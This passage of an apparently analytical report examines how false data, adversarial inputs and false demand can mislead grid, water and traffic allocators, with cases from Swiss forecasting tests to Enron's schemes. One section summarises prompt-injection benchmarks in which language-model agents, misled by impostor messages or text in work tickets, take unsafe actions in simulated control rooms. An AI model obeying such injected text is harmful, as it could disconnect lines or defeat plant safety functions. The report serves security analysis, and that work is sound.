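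Xie, Mo and Sinopoli (2011) showed formally that an attacker who knows the network's layout could evade the residual check and profit consistently from virtual bids at chosen pairs of locations. They illustrated the attack on a test network with 14 connection points.

A company that owns power stations could also profit by falsifying measurements to change electricity prices. *A Framework for Analyzing the Impact of Data Integrity/Quality on Electricity Market* (Choi, 2014) traces how false measurements pass through the state estimate into economic dispatch and then into prices. The dispatch program limits how fast each generator may change its output, and it takes the starting point for that limit from the estimate. False readings can tighten the limit on a chosen generator, so the program leaves some of that generator's capacity unused and the price changes. False reports of whether a circuit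 breaker is open or closed also distort prices, because the program then works with the wrong map of the network.

These results show that a profit is mathematically possible on small test networks. It is less certain that anyone could keep making one for long, because the attacker must hold positions that gain each time the data are wrong, and the market operator records every position.

The physical risk comes from an estimate that shows a line carrying less power than it really does. Zografopoulos and colleagues note that the dispatch program may then send still more power through the line. Equipment overheats, and in severe conditions failures can cascade.

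### Adversarial inputs and data poisoning

None of the attacks described so far requires machine learning. Trained models can be attacked in two further ways. Adversarial inputs, the slightly altered inputs introduced in the previous section, mislead a model that has already been trained. Data poisoning corrupts the data used to train a model, so that the model itself is faulty.

Slight alterations to many inputs can add up because an attacker can make them all push the forecast the same way, so they do not cancel. Suppose a simple forecaster uses 24 hourly temperatures, and a one-degree change in any of them moves its demand forecast by 5 MW. An attacker who shifts all 24 by two degrees in the direction that lowers the forecast changes it by 240 MW, about five times the typical effect of random errors of that size. Neural networks respond less regularly to their inputs, but an attacker who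 can estimate which way each input pushes the output can do the same to them.

Poisoning would work more slowly. Training records that understate demand on cold evenings would make a forecasting model predict too little demand on every cold evening until someone retrained it on clean data. Before training, the attacker would have to alter enough records to outweigh years of accurate ones. The forecasting experiments described below all use adversarial inputs, so they give no evidence about how practical poisoning would be.

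Researchers first developed adversarial inputs for image recognition, and the methods do not always work in other settings. Zografopoulos and colleagues compare an image classifier with a neural network that screens grid measurements for false data. Small pixel changes that left the picture looking almost the same soon fooled the image classifier. With the grid measurements, the success rate stayed low as the changes grew, and the ordinary residual check raised an alarm before the attack worked well. Researchers have since designed alterations that pass both the neural network and the residual check, but increasing the success rate generally weakens the false data's original effect.

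A weather forecast is easier to falsify than a state estimate, as long as nobody compares it with another supplier's forecast. Power-flow equations don't relate tomorrow's temperature to substation meter readings, so operators can't use them to check the forecast. The forecast data also often come from an outside company over the internet.

### A false forecast on the three-generator grid

The three-generator grid from the first section shows what an attacker must achieve with false data. Its two cheaper generators, A and B, together supply 200 MW, and C takes hours to start.

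If an attacker lowers the demand forecast from 220 to 190 MW, the required running capacity, including reserve, falls from 226.6 to 195.7 MW, so C stays off. Real demand then exceeds capacity by 20 MW, as in the previous section, and the operator has to disconnect customers unless someone notices in time to start C or import power.

Other combinations of truth and falsehood turn out very differently.

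| True demand (MW) | False forecast (MW) | Forecast error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 180 | 5% too low | No effect: A and B suffice either way |
| 198 | 194 | 2% too low | C stays off, but A and B still cover demand |
| 205 | 194 | 5% too low | C stays off, and demand exceeds capacity by 5 MW |
| 220 | 190 | 14% too low | C stays off, and demand exceeds capacity by 20 MW |
| 190 | 220 | 16% too high | C runs unnecessarily, and costs rise |

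A 5% error is harmless at 190 MW but cuts people off at 205 MW, because A and B cannot supply that much. The direction of the error also matters. The largest error in the table is an overestimate, so it only wastes money. If C cannot run below 30 MW, for instance, the operator has to take 30 MW from it and reduce B to 60 MW, which raises the hourly cost from $5,600 to $7,100, not counting the cost of starting C.

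False forecasts of wind and solar output can cause the same mistake, because the operator schedules power stations to meet demand minus the expected output of wind and solar farms. If true demand is 220 MW and a false weather forecast leads the operator to expect 30 MW of wind power that never comes, the operator will again conclude that the power stations need to supply only 190 MW, even though the demand forecast is correct.

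### The Swiss experiment of 2019

The best-known early test of such an attack is a 2019 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Their three neural networks forecast Swiss electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and temperature forecasts. The researchers altered only the temperature forecasts, by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C).

The attacker in these tests did not know the forecasting model's internal settings. In one version, the attacker could build an imitation of the model from historical data. In the other, the attacker could send the model trial inputs and see its forecasts, as might be possible with a commercial forecasting service.

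| Type of neural network | Average error, honest data | Average error, attacker with historical data | Average error, attacker with trial access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Chen and colleagues also tried smaller and larger alterations on the recurrent network. Altering the temperature by one degree moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 MW, in a country whose demand in the data ranged from about 6,500 to 9,500 MW. Altering it by five degrees moved some by more than 1,200 MW, and the altered temperature curve still looked much like the real one.

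The researchers then gave the false forecasts to a simulated operator for ten weeks. With forecasts pushed downwards, load shedding occurred on 19 of 70 days (27%) when the attacker had historical data and on 22 (31%) when the attacker had trial access. In one case the operator left a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand exceeded the capacity of the generators that were running. On 86 to 90% of days, the scheduled generators could not change their output fast enough to follow real demand. In a separate test, forecasts pushed upwards raised costs instead, on some days by as much as the cost of four to five hours of normal operation.

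These results are better evidence about the forecasters than about the Swiss grid. The simulated operator had seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW, no limits on power lines and a reserve of 3%. The generators averaged 1,700 MW each, so one wrong decision removed a very large block of supply, and whether customers lost power on a given day depended partly on how much spare capacity the remaining generators happened to leave. The operator also scheduled generators once a day and could then dispatch only those already running. A real operator revises its forecast during the day, trades with neighbouring countries and can call on plants that start quickly.

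The attacker also had the advantage of an imitation trained on exactly the same data as the real forecaster, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less or different data could have made it less effective. They don't report how often the simulated grid failed to follow demand without an attack, so the figure of 86 to 90% is hard to interpret. On the other hand, leaving out the power lines may have made the attack look weaker than it would be on a real grid, where a schedule has more constraints to violate.

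### Why a bad forecast can do little harm

A more recent experiment had a much milder result. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) simulated factories that shift their electricity use to cheap hours. A neural network forecast the next day's German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and from the previous day's prices, and an optimiser used these price forecasts to plan production. The researchers altered the network's inputs, then calculated the factories' electricity costs using the true prices from November 2024.

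The factories kept about 90% or more of their savings from flexible scheduling as long as the alterations were too small for a person to notice. The table shows the results for four industrial processes under the more damaging of two kinds of attack. The large alteration is five times the small one, and Kortmann and Cramer consider it easy to spot.

| Process | Monthly saving without an attack | Loss from small alterations | Loss from large alterations |
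|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

One attack pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. The other tried to reverse the day's price pattern, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first produced errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factories more.

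For example, suppose a factory must run for two of four hours, and the true electricity prices in those hours are €40, €60, €90 and €50 per megawatt-hour. It should run in the first and fourth hours, at a cost of €90 for each megawatt it uses.

- A false forecast that adds €30 to every hour has an average error of €30. The first and fourth hours still look cheapest, so the factory chooses them and loses nothing.
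- A false forecast of €80, €60, €30 and €70 also has an average error of €30. Now the second and third hours look cheapest, and the factory pays €150.

Average error measures how much the numbers have changed, but the cost of a decision depends on whether their order has changed. Similarly, in the three-generator grid, a forecast can be far off without crossing the point at which the operator would start C.

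The factories also fared better than the simulated Swiss grid because they relied on price forecasts rather than demand forecasts. A price forecast affects only which production plan looks cheapest. The limits on the machinery and storage tanks do not depend on it, so the factory can carry out any plan it might choose, and the worst outcome is a higher bill. A demand forecast determines how much generation must be ready, so a wrong one can leave the operator with a schedule that cannot meet real demand at any price. The factory result is therefore reassuring about electricity users who respond to prices, but it provides little evidence about a grid operator deciding which power stations to run.

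The harm to the factories could also be greater than this, because Kortmann and Cramer used a fairly simple method of inverting prices and think a more sophisticated one might do more damage. However, they gave their attacker full knowledge of the forecasting network, which a real attacker would seldom have. They also judged for themselves which alterations a person would notice and did not test this on control-room staff. The attack was less effective in summer, when solar power gives the day's prices a strong pattern that was hard to reverse, and flexible scheduling still paid even under the largest alterations.

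### Wind, solar and recovery from a blackout

In the same experiment, the largest alterations were to the solar and onshore wind forecasts. Some of them implied sunshine at night or negative output. The researchers removed these because anyone would recognise them as impossible, and on some days this removed a large part of the cruder attack.

Falsified wind data is harder to rule out. Kortmann and Cramer cite earlier studies in which false wind and solar forecasts caused high costs and potential instability in simulated grids, and one which found that wind forecasters were especially easy to mislead when winds were strong. One reason to worry about wind speed in particular is that a turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches full output. In that range, a forecast speed that is 10% too low makes the expected power about 27% too low. Training forecasters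 on altered examples makes them harder to mislead but somewhat less accurate in everyday use.

A grid recovering from a blackout has much less room for these errors. Operators reconnect customers in stages and must know how much load each stage will bring back. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack*, simulated an attack on this process using a standard model of a local network with 123 connection points, which they divided into four small grids that restart separately. They altered the weather data behind the load forecasts at seven points, planned the restoration from the false forecasts, and checked the plan against the true loads.

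Three of the four small grids failed the check at some stage. What stands out is how small the errors were:

| Small grid and stage | Load in the plan (kW) | True load (kW) | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 4, stage 1 | 648 | 669 | 3.2% | Passed |
| Grid 4, stage 2 | 2,822 | 2,844 | 0.8% | Failed |
| Grid 2, stage 3 | 3,004 | 3,013 | 0.3% | Failed |
| Grid 3, stage 3 | 1,469 | 1,475 | 0.4% | Failed |

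Grid 4 coped with an extra 21 kW in the first stage but failed with an extra 22 kW in the second. In the first stage, the source that the others follow could use its full range. After that, the model limited how much that source's output could change between stages, to protect the frequency, and kept many other sources at fixed outputs, so the grid had almost no room to absorb an unexpected change.

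Chao and colleagues interpret this as a vulnerability to attack, and it is one, but forecasts are usually wrong by more than 0.8% even without tampering. The best network in the Swiss experiment had an average error of 1.5% for a whole country, and the load on a few streets is harder to predict. A restoration plan that fails because of a difference of 9 kW in 3,000 would probably fail without any attacker. The restoration experiment also treated the untampered forecast as the true load, and it counted a plan as failed when the equations had no solution within their limits, which does not show that a second blackout would follow. The result is better evidence that restoration plans need slack than that attackers could easily stop a city from recovering.

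### False readings in water networks

The residual check also applies to water networks, where the change in a tank's volume must equal inflow minus outflow. If a false reading shows the tank from the previous section as full, the PLC keeps the pump off, and the real level reaches the safe minimum after 12 hours. Anyone who compares the meters will see the problem much sooner, because the level cannot stay at the top with the pump off and 500 cubic metres leaving every hour.

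As on the grid, an attacker can make the readings agree again by also falsifying the flow meter. A false low reading instead keeps the pump running until the tank overflows. Neither case needs AI, since the PLC applies a simple, sound rule to a false reading.

Researchers compared ways of detecting such attacks in a 2017 contest, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL). Seven teams received simulated control-room data from C-Town, a model based on a real medium-sized water network. Some of the simulated attacks altered tank readings, and some also hid their effects from the control room. The organisers scored how quickly and accurately each team's method found the attacks. The winning team compared the reported data with a simulation of the network's hydraulics, which extends the tank calculation to every pipe and pump.

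The contest showed that good detection is possible when the data contain enough independent clues. But its attacks were fixed in advance, so it did not test any method against an attacker who knew how the method worked and adjusted the false readings to evade it. A small utility may also lack an accurate hydraulic model or enough meters to cross-check readings. It then depends on the hours of supply stored in its tanks and on someone checking a tank in person.

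## Weak points in learned decision rules and AI agents

A false forecast can lead an allocator to a bad decision even when its calculation is sound. If the allocator learned its decision rule from examples or by trial and error, the calculation can also be wrong, sometimes even when the data is accurate. The added risk depends on what a conventional optimiser would have done with the same input. Few researchers have tested this directly, so the comparison is often inferred from how the two kinds of software work.

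### Surrogate models for power flow

Optimal power flow extends economic dispatch to the whole network. It finds the cheapest combination of generator outputs that keeps every line within its capacity and every voltage within its range. The exact equations are slow to solve, which makes surrogate models attractive. To train a neural network as a surrogate, engineers solve the problem conventionally for thousands of demand patterns, then adjust the network's parameters until its outputs for those patterns come close to the stored solutions.

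Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, did this for four test networks with 57 to 793 connection points. They generated 55,000 demand patterns for each network and kept 5,000 for a final test. One design predicted generator settings, then used a conventional program to calculate the resulting flows, and was 40 to 140 times faster than the full optimiser. The other predicted the voltage at every point and was at least 6,780 times faster. By the researchers' measure of cost, all the models came within 4.2% of the optimum.

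Low average error does not guarantee that every answer is safe. In simplified form, the training process minimises:

average squared error + weight × average squared violation of limits

Both terms are averages, so a rare bad answer barely affects them. If a surrogate overloads a line by 50 MW in one of 5,000 test cases and respects the limit in the rest, the average violation is 0.01 MW.

The cheapest solution also tends to lie on a limit, where any error in the wrong direction breaks it. In the three-generator grid with 220 MW of demand, the best dispatch is 100 MW from A, 100 MW from B and 20 MW from C. A surrogate that answers 101, 100 and 19 has an average error of only 0.7 MW, but A cannot produce 101 MW. The harm is slight in this case because A stops at 100 MW and another generator supplies the missing 1 MW. A power line, however, does not limit its own current, so an overload can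 continue until the line overheats or protective equipment disconnects it.

Most violations in the final test were small, but some were large, including the voltage design's breaches of generator limits on the 118-point and 300-point networks. Giraud and colleagues then used formal verification to calculate a ceiling on the violations for every demand pattern in the range, including those outside the sample. The ceilings were higher than any violation seen in the test. Penalising worst cases during training lowered the ceilings, by at least 55% for generator output in the first design. Defenders therefore cannot use a good score on sampled data to bound what an attacker might achieve by searching for the worst input.

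A conventional optimiser would also be vulnerable to false demand data. It would respect every limit for the demand it was given, but the real flows could still break those limits. A surrogate adds its own errors to those caused by the false data. The researchers did not feed false data to both, so the size of the extra risk is unknown.

### Which measurements to protect first

A utility with a limited budget might start by protecting the inputs that most affect the surrogate's answers. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, found that influence alone is a poor guide. A false reading at an influential point may be easy to spot because it no longer fits the readings around it. They therefore scored each input with a ratio:

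vulnerability = influence on the dispatch ÷ influence on an anomaly detector

In a hypothetical example, an input that scores 8 for dispatch and 4 for detection has a vulnerability of 8/4 = 2. An input that scores 6 and 1 has a vulnerability of 6/1 = 6, so it deserves protection first even though it affects the dispatch less.

To check the ratio, the researchers altered one input at a time by the largest amount that a detector would miss, and measured how much the surrogate's outputs changed. They repeated this with six detectors. The table shows how many of the most exposed 10% of inputs each ranking method identified.

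| Test network | Number of inputs | Ranking by influence alone | Ranking by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 44 | 20–60% | 80% |
| 57 points | 84 | 22–33% | 78–89% |
| 118 points | 198 | 20–25% | 70–75% |

On the largest network, a utility that protected the 20 most influential inputs would have covered four or five of the 20 most exposed ones, compared with 14 or 15 if it had chosen inputs by the ratio.

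Chowdhury and colleagues changed one input at a time, so their ranking is weak evidence about an attacker who falsifies several readings so that they agree. They also measured the harm using only the surrogate. Falsifying many of the same inputs would probably also distort a conventional optimiser's output, since the surrogate imitates one, but the experiment does not show this.

### The smallest change that leaves no solution

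Some inputs defeat any allocator, learned or not. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, looked for the smallest change in demand that leaves a simplified power-flow problem with no solution. If δ(i) is the change in demand at point i, the problem is:

minimise the sum of δ(i)² over all points i

subject to: no dispatch meets the changed demand within every generator and line limit

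Suppose running generators A and B can supply 200 MW in total, and demand is 190 MW. Any rise above 10 MW makes dispatch impossible. A rise of 10 MW at one point scores 10² = 100, while a rise of 5 MW at each of two points scores only 5² + 5² = 50. The measure therefore favours small changes in many places. Even if total demand stays the same, a rise in one town and a fall in another can also overload the line between them.

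Finding the smallest change that breaks the dispatch is much harder than solving the dispatch. The researchers used one calculation to search for ever smaller changes that break it, and another to search for a rule by which the generators could absorb every change up to a certain size. If the two results are equal, no smaller harmful change exists. They were within 1% of each other on six of seven test networks. On the seventh, which had 118 points, the smallest harmful change found scored 0.580, but the researchers could rule out only harmful changes below 0.409.

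On the 57-point network, the score was 0.0547, made up of slight increases and decreases at many points. If the score uses the customary unit of 100 MW, it corresponds to a change of 23 MW at a single point, or about 3.6 MW at each of the network's 42 loads. Each change would be hard to notice, but together they could amount to as much as 12% of the network's 1,250 MW demand.

A defender can use such a figure to measure how much room the grid has left. The model lets generators change their output freely within their limits, whatever the cost, so a real grid with slower generators could run into trouble sooner. But real operators can start more power stations, given time. Chevalier and Wheeler do not expect their method to work well yet on networks with thousands of points.

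If demand really changes in this way, no safe dispatch exists, so replacing the AI with an optimiser would not help. If only the data are false, an optimiser has the advantage of reporting that it can find no solution, which alerts staff. A neural network returns numbers for any input, and those numbers may look plausible.

### A learned traffic signal

Reinforcement learning gives a controller a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the system. At a traffic junction, the state might be the queue and waiting time in each lane, the action which lights turn green for the next ten seconds, and the reward the reduction in queues and waiting time.

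In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) used deep reinforcement learning to train a traffic-signal controller on a simulation of a real junction in Cologne. The controller relied on reports that vehicles send by radio. The attacker could see only one of the four roads into the junction and could only add false vehicles to the queues in that road's two lanes.

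| Controller and attack | Average wait, up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, random false queues | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Learned, attacker with an imitation of the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Learned, attacker who always reports the longest queue allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds. The crudest deliberate attack did at least as much damage as the one that used a trained imitation, and knowing the controller's internal settings gave almost no advantage. The weak point was therefore the unverified reports, and keeping the AI model secret would hardly have helped. With ten false vehicles per lane, the attacker who used the imitation cut the average wait on the attacker's own road from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds and raised it on the other three roads from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

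A fixed timing plan, which does not use reports, produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction. The learned controller still produced shorter waits in every case in the table. Its average wait was longer, at 56.4 seconds, only when the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the controller and the ability to falsify reports from all four roads in either direction. Drivers would therefore have waited longer under the fixed plan than they did under the learned controller during the realistic attacks.

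Saleh and colleagues did not test a conventional adaptive system such as SCOOT. SCOOT would probably also give more green time to a road with a false queue if it received the same reports. However, it counts vehicles with detectors in the road, and an attacker cannot add to those counts just by sending a radio message. The results come from a simulation of a single junction, so they do not show whether neighbouring signals would absorb the delay or spread it.

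### A learned grid controller

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a reinforcement-learning agent that relieves overloaded power lines, mainly by changing how lines connect at substations. The agent worked in five-minute steps on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. The researchers altered only the data the agent received, not the grid itself.

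The researchers compared three sources of false data. The first imitated ordinary faults, such as missing or wrong measurements. The second altered every measurement at every step by up to 10%, in the direction most likely to change the agent's choice. The third was another reinforcement-learning program, which had learned when and how to interfere.

Under the first two attacks, the agent mostly earned more than 90% of its normal reward and kept the grid running for more than 90% of the normal time. Under the learned attacker, both figures fell below 30%. A grid that would normally have run for 1,000 steps, or about 83 hours, would have failed within 25 hours. The learned attacker changed 53 of the agent's decisions per 1,000 steps, while the constant small alterations changed fewer than two.

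A controller that copes with random faults may therefore still fail against an attacker who chooses when to strike. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the learned attacker could also replace a measurement with zero or a very large number, and state estimation would catch many such values before they reached a real controller.

Tjhay and colleagues did not test a conventional optimiser on the same false data. An optimiser given a false line flow could also switch the wrong line. Their results show that this agent was fragile, but not that it was more fragile than the software it might replace.

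### Hidden instructions for language models

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats text in its input as an instruction because it cannot reliably separate instructions from the material it is reading. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, in which the text sits in a document, email or record that the model reads later. Rafy (2026) points out in *TwinGridShield* that in a control room the text could arrive in a maintenance ticket, a supplier's document or a note attached to an alarm. A conventional optimiser would ignore such text because it accepts only numbers in fixed fields.

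The harm depends on what the model can do. A read-only assistant can leave a warning out of a summary, give bad advice or reveal confidential data, but the grid changes only if a person acts on what it writes. California's outage agents are read-only. A misleading sentence in an outage request could in principle distort their analysis, and the reviewers would have to catch the error. If an agent can issue commands, injected text can affect which tool it uses and what values it enters, so a sentence in a work order could lead it to disconnect a power line.

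Rafy lists five published language-model systems for power grids. Four can carry out actions, but none of those four is reported to have a fixed check of each action's physical effect before release. Checking a command's format is not enough, because all 421 unsafe commands passed a format check in a simulation on a 14-point grid. Rafy generated the commands with a random program set to propose something unsafe 84% of the time, so their number does not show how often a real language model would follow an attacker's instructions.

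Tests of real models give very different rates:

- *NetInjectBench* (2026) covers agents that manage computer networks, a task similar to utility operations in that the agents read tickets and logs and then act. Without defences, agents chose unsafe actions in 82.5% of attack trials. Safety instructions reduced this to 25.6%, and a second model pass that screened the material reduced it to 10%.
- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants and more than 271,000 attempts on general tasks such as coding. Success rates against the 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted only if the agent did something harmful and also concealed it, which helps to explain the lower figures.

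An attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed even at the lowest rate. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

CISA and its partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, mainly because the models are unreliable and can invent plausible false information even when nobody is attacking them. The agencies also advise utilities to send data out of the OT network to AI systems, so that those systems don't need permanent access to the network. ERCOT's idea of a model that recommends load shedding would leave the decision to staff, but they would have little time to check the recommendation in an emergency.

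### A simulated control room

The test closest to a working plant is *NRT-Bench* (2026), by Lee, Choi and colleagues. Five language-model agents, each with its own role, ran a simulated nuclear power station while an attacker sent up to ten messages posing as a regulator, a manager, a supplier or another AI assistant. An attack succeeded if the simulator calculated that the plant had lost one of six critical safety functions.

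The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded, depending on the model. Fifty of the attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. In a separate round, the researchers generated new attacks for each of two models, and the success rates were 23.7% and 37.5%. Replayed attacks may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the target.

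Defences that helped one model did not necessarily help another. With every guardrail switched on and the plant starting in a normal state, adding an AI safety adviser cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4%, but the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. Each figure comes from about 72 sessions, so the rise of about seven sessions could be chance, but the gap between the two models is too large to be chance. The Claude adviser approved many impostors' requests that the GPT adviser vetoed. A utility that changes its model would therefore need to retest its defences.

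The plant was a simple text simulation, and none of the four models was its developer's most capable. Lee and colleagues also did not test trained operators on the same messages. That comparison would be more useful than one with a conventional control system, which would not have read the messages, because a human crew would have read them and impostors deceive people too.

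## Creating false demand without breaking in

In the traffic-signal experiment by Saleh and colleagues, the controller responded to false queues as its designers intended it to respond to real ones. When the attacker used an imitation of the controller to add as many as ten false vehicles per lane, the attacker's road received 66% of the green time instead of 46%, and drivers on the other roads waited longer.

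False demand consists of requests, bids or signals that do not reflect real need but that an allocator serves as designed. In a broad sense, these are also false data. Falsifying a meter or a weather feed means altering someone else's data, whereas false demand arrives through a channel that the operator opened to customers, drivers or traders. False demand is also harder to check. Operators can check a grid's meters against one another because physical laws relate their readings, but no such law relates a taxi order to whether the customer will take the ride.

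False demand differs from ordinary self-interest, in which people want what they ask for, as when a driver takes a shortcut or a household charges its car when electricity is cheap. A useful test is whether the requester would use the resource if the allocator supplied it. By this test, mild false demand is common, as when someone orders from two taxi apps and cancels the slower car. It becomes an attack when people create it to cause harm or to take money they have not earned.

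### Taxis in Moscow and San Francisco

On the morning of 1 September 2022, several dozen drivers for Yandex Taxi, a Russian ride-hailing service, received bulk orders to the Fili district of Moscow. A jam formed on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into the city centre. VICE's *Hackers Create Traffic Jam in Moscow by Ordering Dozens of Taxis* reports that Yandex confirmed the orders and called them an attempt to disrupt the service. According to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022), traffic on part of the road stood still for about 40 minutes, and Yandex later said it had reworked its routing algorithm.

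Other details are less certain. A widely shared post said that hackers had sent every available taxi, but Yandex put the number at several dozen, and Newsweek could not verify the accompanying video. The Runway, an Australian air force website, repeats a second-hand report that the jam lasted three hours. Accounts linked to the hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility, but Yandex had not confirmed who the attackers were, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

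It is also unclear whether the attackers broke in. Newsweek reports that Yandex fixed a technical vulnerability behind the incident, so the attackers may have exploited it to place the orders instead of using ordinary accounts. Either way, the jam formed because the dispatch system sent drivers to customers who did not exist.

The San Francisco case did not require exploiting any flaw. According to software engineer Riley Walz, 50 people went at dusk in July 2025 to what he called the city's longest dead-end street, where they all ordered Waymo driverless taxis at the same time and nobody took a ride. SFist (2025) reports that each person paid a $5 no-show fee, which makes $250 in total. Fortune (2026) reports that the pile-up led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) describes the shutdown as limited to the immediate area.

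Most of this depends on the organiser's account. Carscoops notes that the stunt became public only when Walz posted about it in October. The often-repeated figure of 50 cars is also better evidence of how many people ordered than of how many cars arrived.

Neither incident depended on AI, since any program that sends an available car to each order could produce the same crowd. The harm was also brief and local. But the two cases show that a dispatcher can choose a sensible car for every order and still send far more cars than a street can hold.

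### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

Google Maps estimates traffic from the movement of phones. In a video published in early 2020, the German artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a handcart containing 99 phones along an empty street while the map changed from green to red.

Weckert told a German newspaper that each phone had its own SIM card and was using the app to navigate, according to Android Authority. He also described limits that are not obvious from the video. The jam did not appear if the cart stopped, and a single car passing at normal speed made the map show normal traffic again. The trick would therefore have failed on a busy street, where a false jam would affect the most people.

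The Japan Media Arts Festival's award page for *Google Maps Hacks* describes the work as sending cars onto other routes. That is plausible for drivers planning a trip at the time, but the page doesn't give a count of diverted cars. The video is good evidence that the map could change, but not that cars took other routes as a result.

The phones sent accurate positions and speeds, so a check for tampering would have found nothing. The mistake was to infer that 99 slow phones meant a street full of slow vehicles.

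### One false vehicle at a junction

Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and a roadside computer can use these messages to time traffic lights. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied one such system, I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. I-SIG uses conventional optimisation, not machine learning. It had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California.

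The researchers assumed that the attacker controlled the radio messages of one vehicle, which used its true identity and a valid digital certificate but gave a false position and speed. They tried every false report the vehicle could make in each of 873 snapshots of simulated traffic at a typical junction. On average, the worst report raised total delay by 68.1%, which would make traffic slower than it would be without I-SIG. If drivers would lose 100 hours without the system, they would lose 73.4 hours with it and about 123.4 hours (73.4 × 1.681) with it under attack.

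One vehicle could strongly affect a program that minimises delay for more than 100 because the developers had limited each plan to two stages. The roadside computer had only a few seconds to make each plan, and two stages gave each direction one turn at green. With only one chance to serve every vehicle, the program held the light for a late vehicle, even a fake one. Plans with five stages could leave that vehicle for a later turn, and the attack's average increase in delay fell to 11.5%. Without an attack, the two-stage limit added only 6.5% to total delay, so ordinary testing gave the developers little reason to reject it.

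Longer plans do not solve the problem while many vehicles lack radios, because I-SIG infers undetected vehicles from the positions of detected ones. One false report can therefore create an imaginary queue. The researchers tested this in a simulation of a real junction, using traffic they had filmed and counted there. The table shows how much total delay rose when the attacker interfered with every signal plan for an hour.

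| Share of vehicles with radios | Two-stage plans (the default) | Five-stage plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 5% |
| 75% | 62% | 182% |
| 50% | 64% | 193% |
| 25% | 46% | 133% |

In the five-stage runs with missing radios, queues for left turns grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. During one such jam, about 22% of vehicles on the affected road needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

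These figures come from simulations of single junctions in which the attacker knew the signal program and could run a copy of it. Hardware at the junction still enforced the minimum and maximum green times, so the attacker could waste green time but not hold a light green indefinitely.

*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker with less knowledge, who could not see I-SIG's program and instead trained a simple imitation of it on 30 hours of simulated traffic. Total delay rose by 19% with one false vehicle per signal plan and by 23% with up to ten. These increases are much smaller than those in the 2018 study, but the comparison is rough because the simulated junctions differed.

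Replacing the optimiser with a learned controller does not remove the weakness. Saleh and colleagues repeated their attack on five separately trained controllers. The average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds with up to ten false vehicles per lane, and all five controllers performed worse.

### Enron's invented congestion

The best-documented case of creating false demand for profit took place in California's electricity market more than twenty years ago and involved no AI. The state opened the market to competition in 1998. Traders submitted schedules showing how much power they planned to move and where their customers would use it. If the scheduled power exceeded a line's capacity, the grid operator paid traders to change their schedules.

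Enron, a Texas energy company, exploited this rule. In a scheme its traders called Load Shift, the company overstated its customers' demand in one part of the state and understated it in another, then collected money for correcting the difference.

A hypothetical example shows how this can pay. A line from north to south can carry 1,000 MW, and other companies have scheduled 900 MW. A trader whose southern customers need 50 MW schedules 250 MW, which brings the total to 1,150 MW. The operator offers $30 for each megawatt-hour that a company withdraws from its schedule. The trader withdraws 150 MW of false demand and earns $4,500 an hour. Real demand for the line was only 950 MW, so it would not have been full.

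In another scheme, Death Star, Enron scheduled power in a loop. It earned a payment for scheduling power against the direction of congestion, and scheduled the same amount back over lines outside the operator's control. Overall, no power moved and the congestion did not ease. The operator could see only its own part of the loop, where the schedule appeared to relieve congestion.

In October 2002, Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's West Coast trading, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. According to the US Department of Justice, he admitted that Enron had misrepresented the demand it meant to serve and had created false congestion. The *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity, concluded that many of the trading strategies broke the market's rules against gaming. It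 also found that a real supply shortage and badly designed rules had made the manipulation possible, so Enron was not solely to blame for the California crisis.

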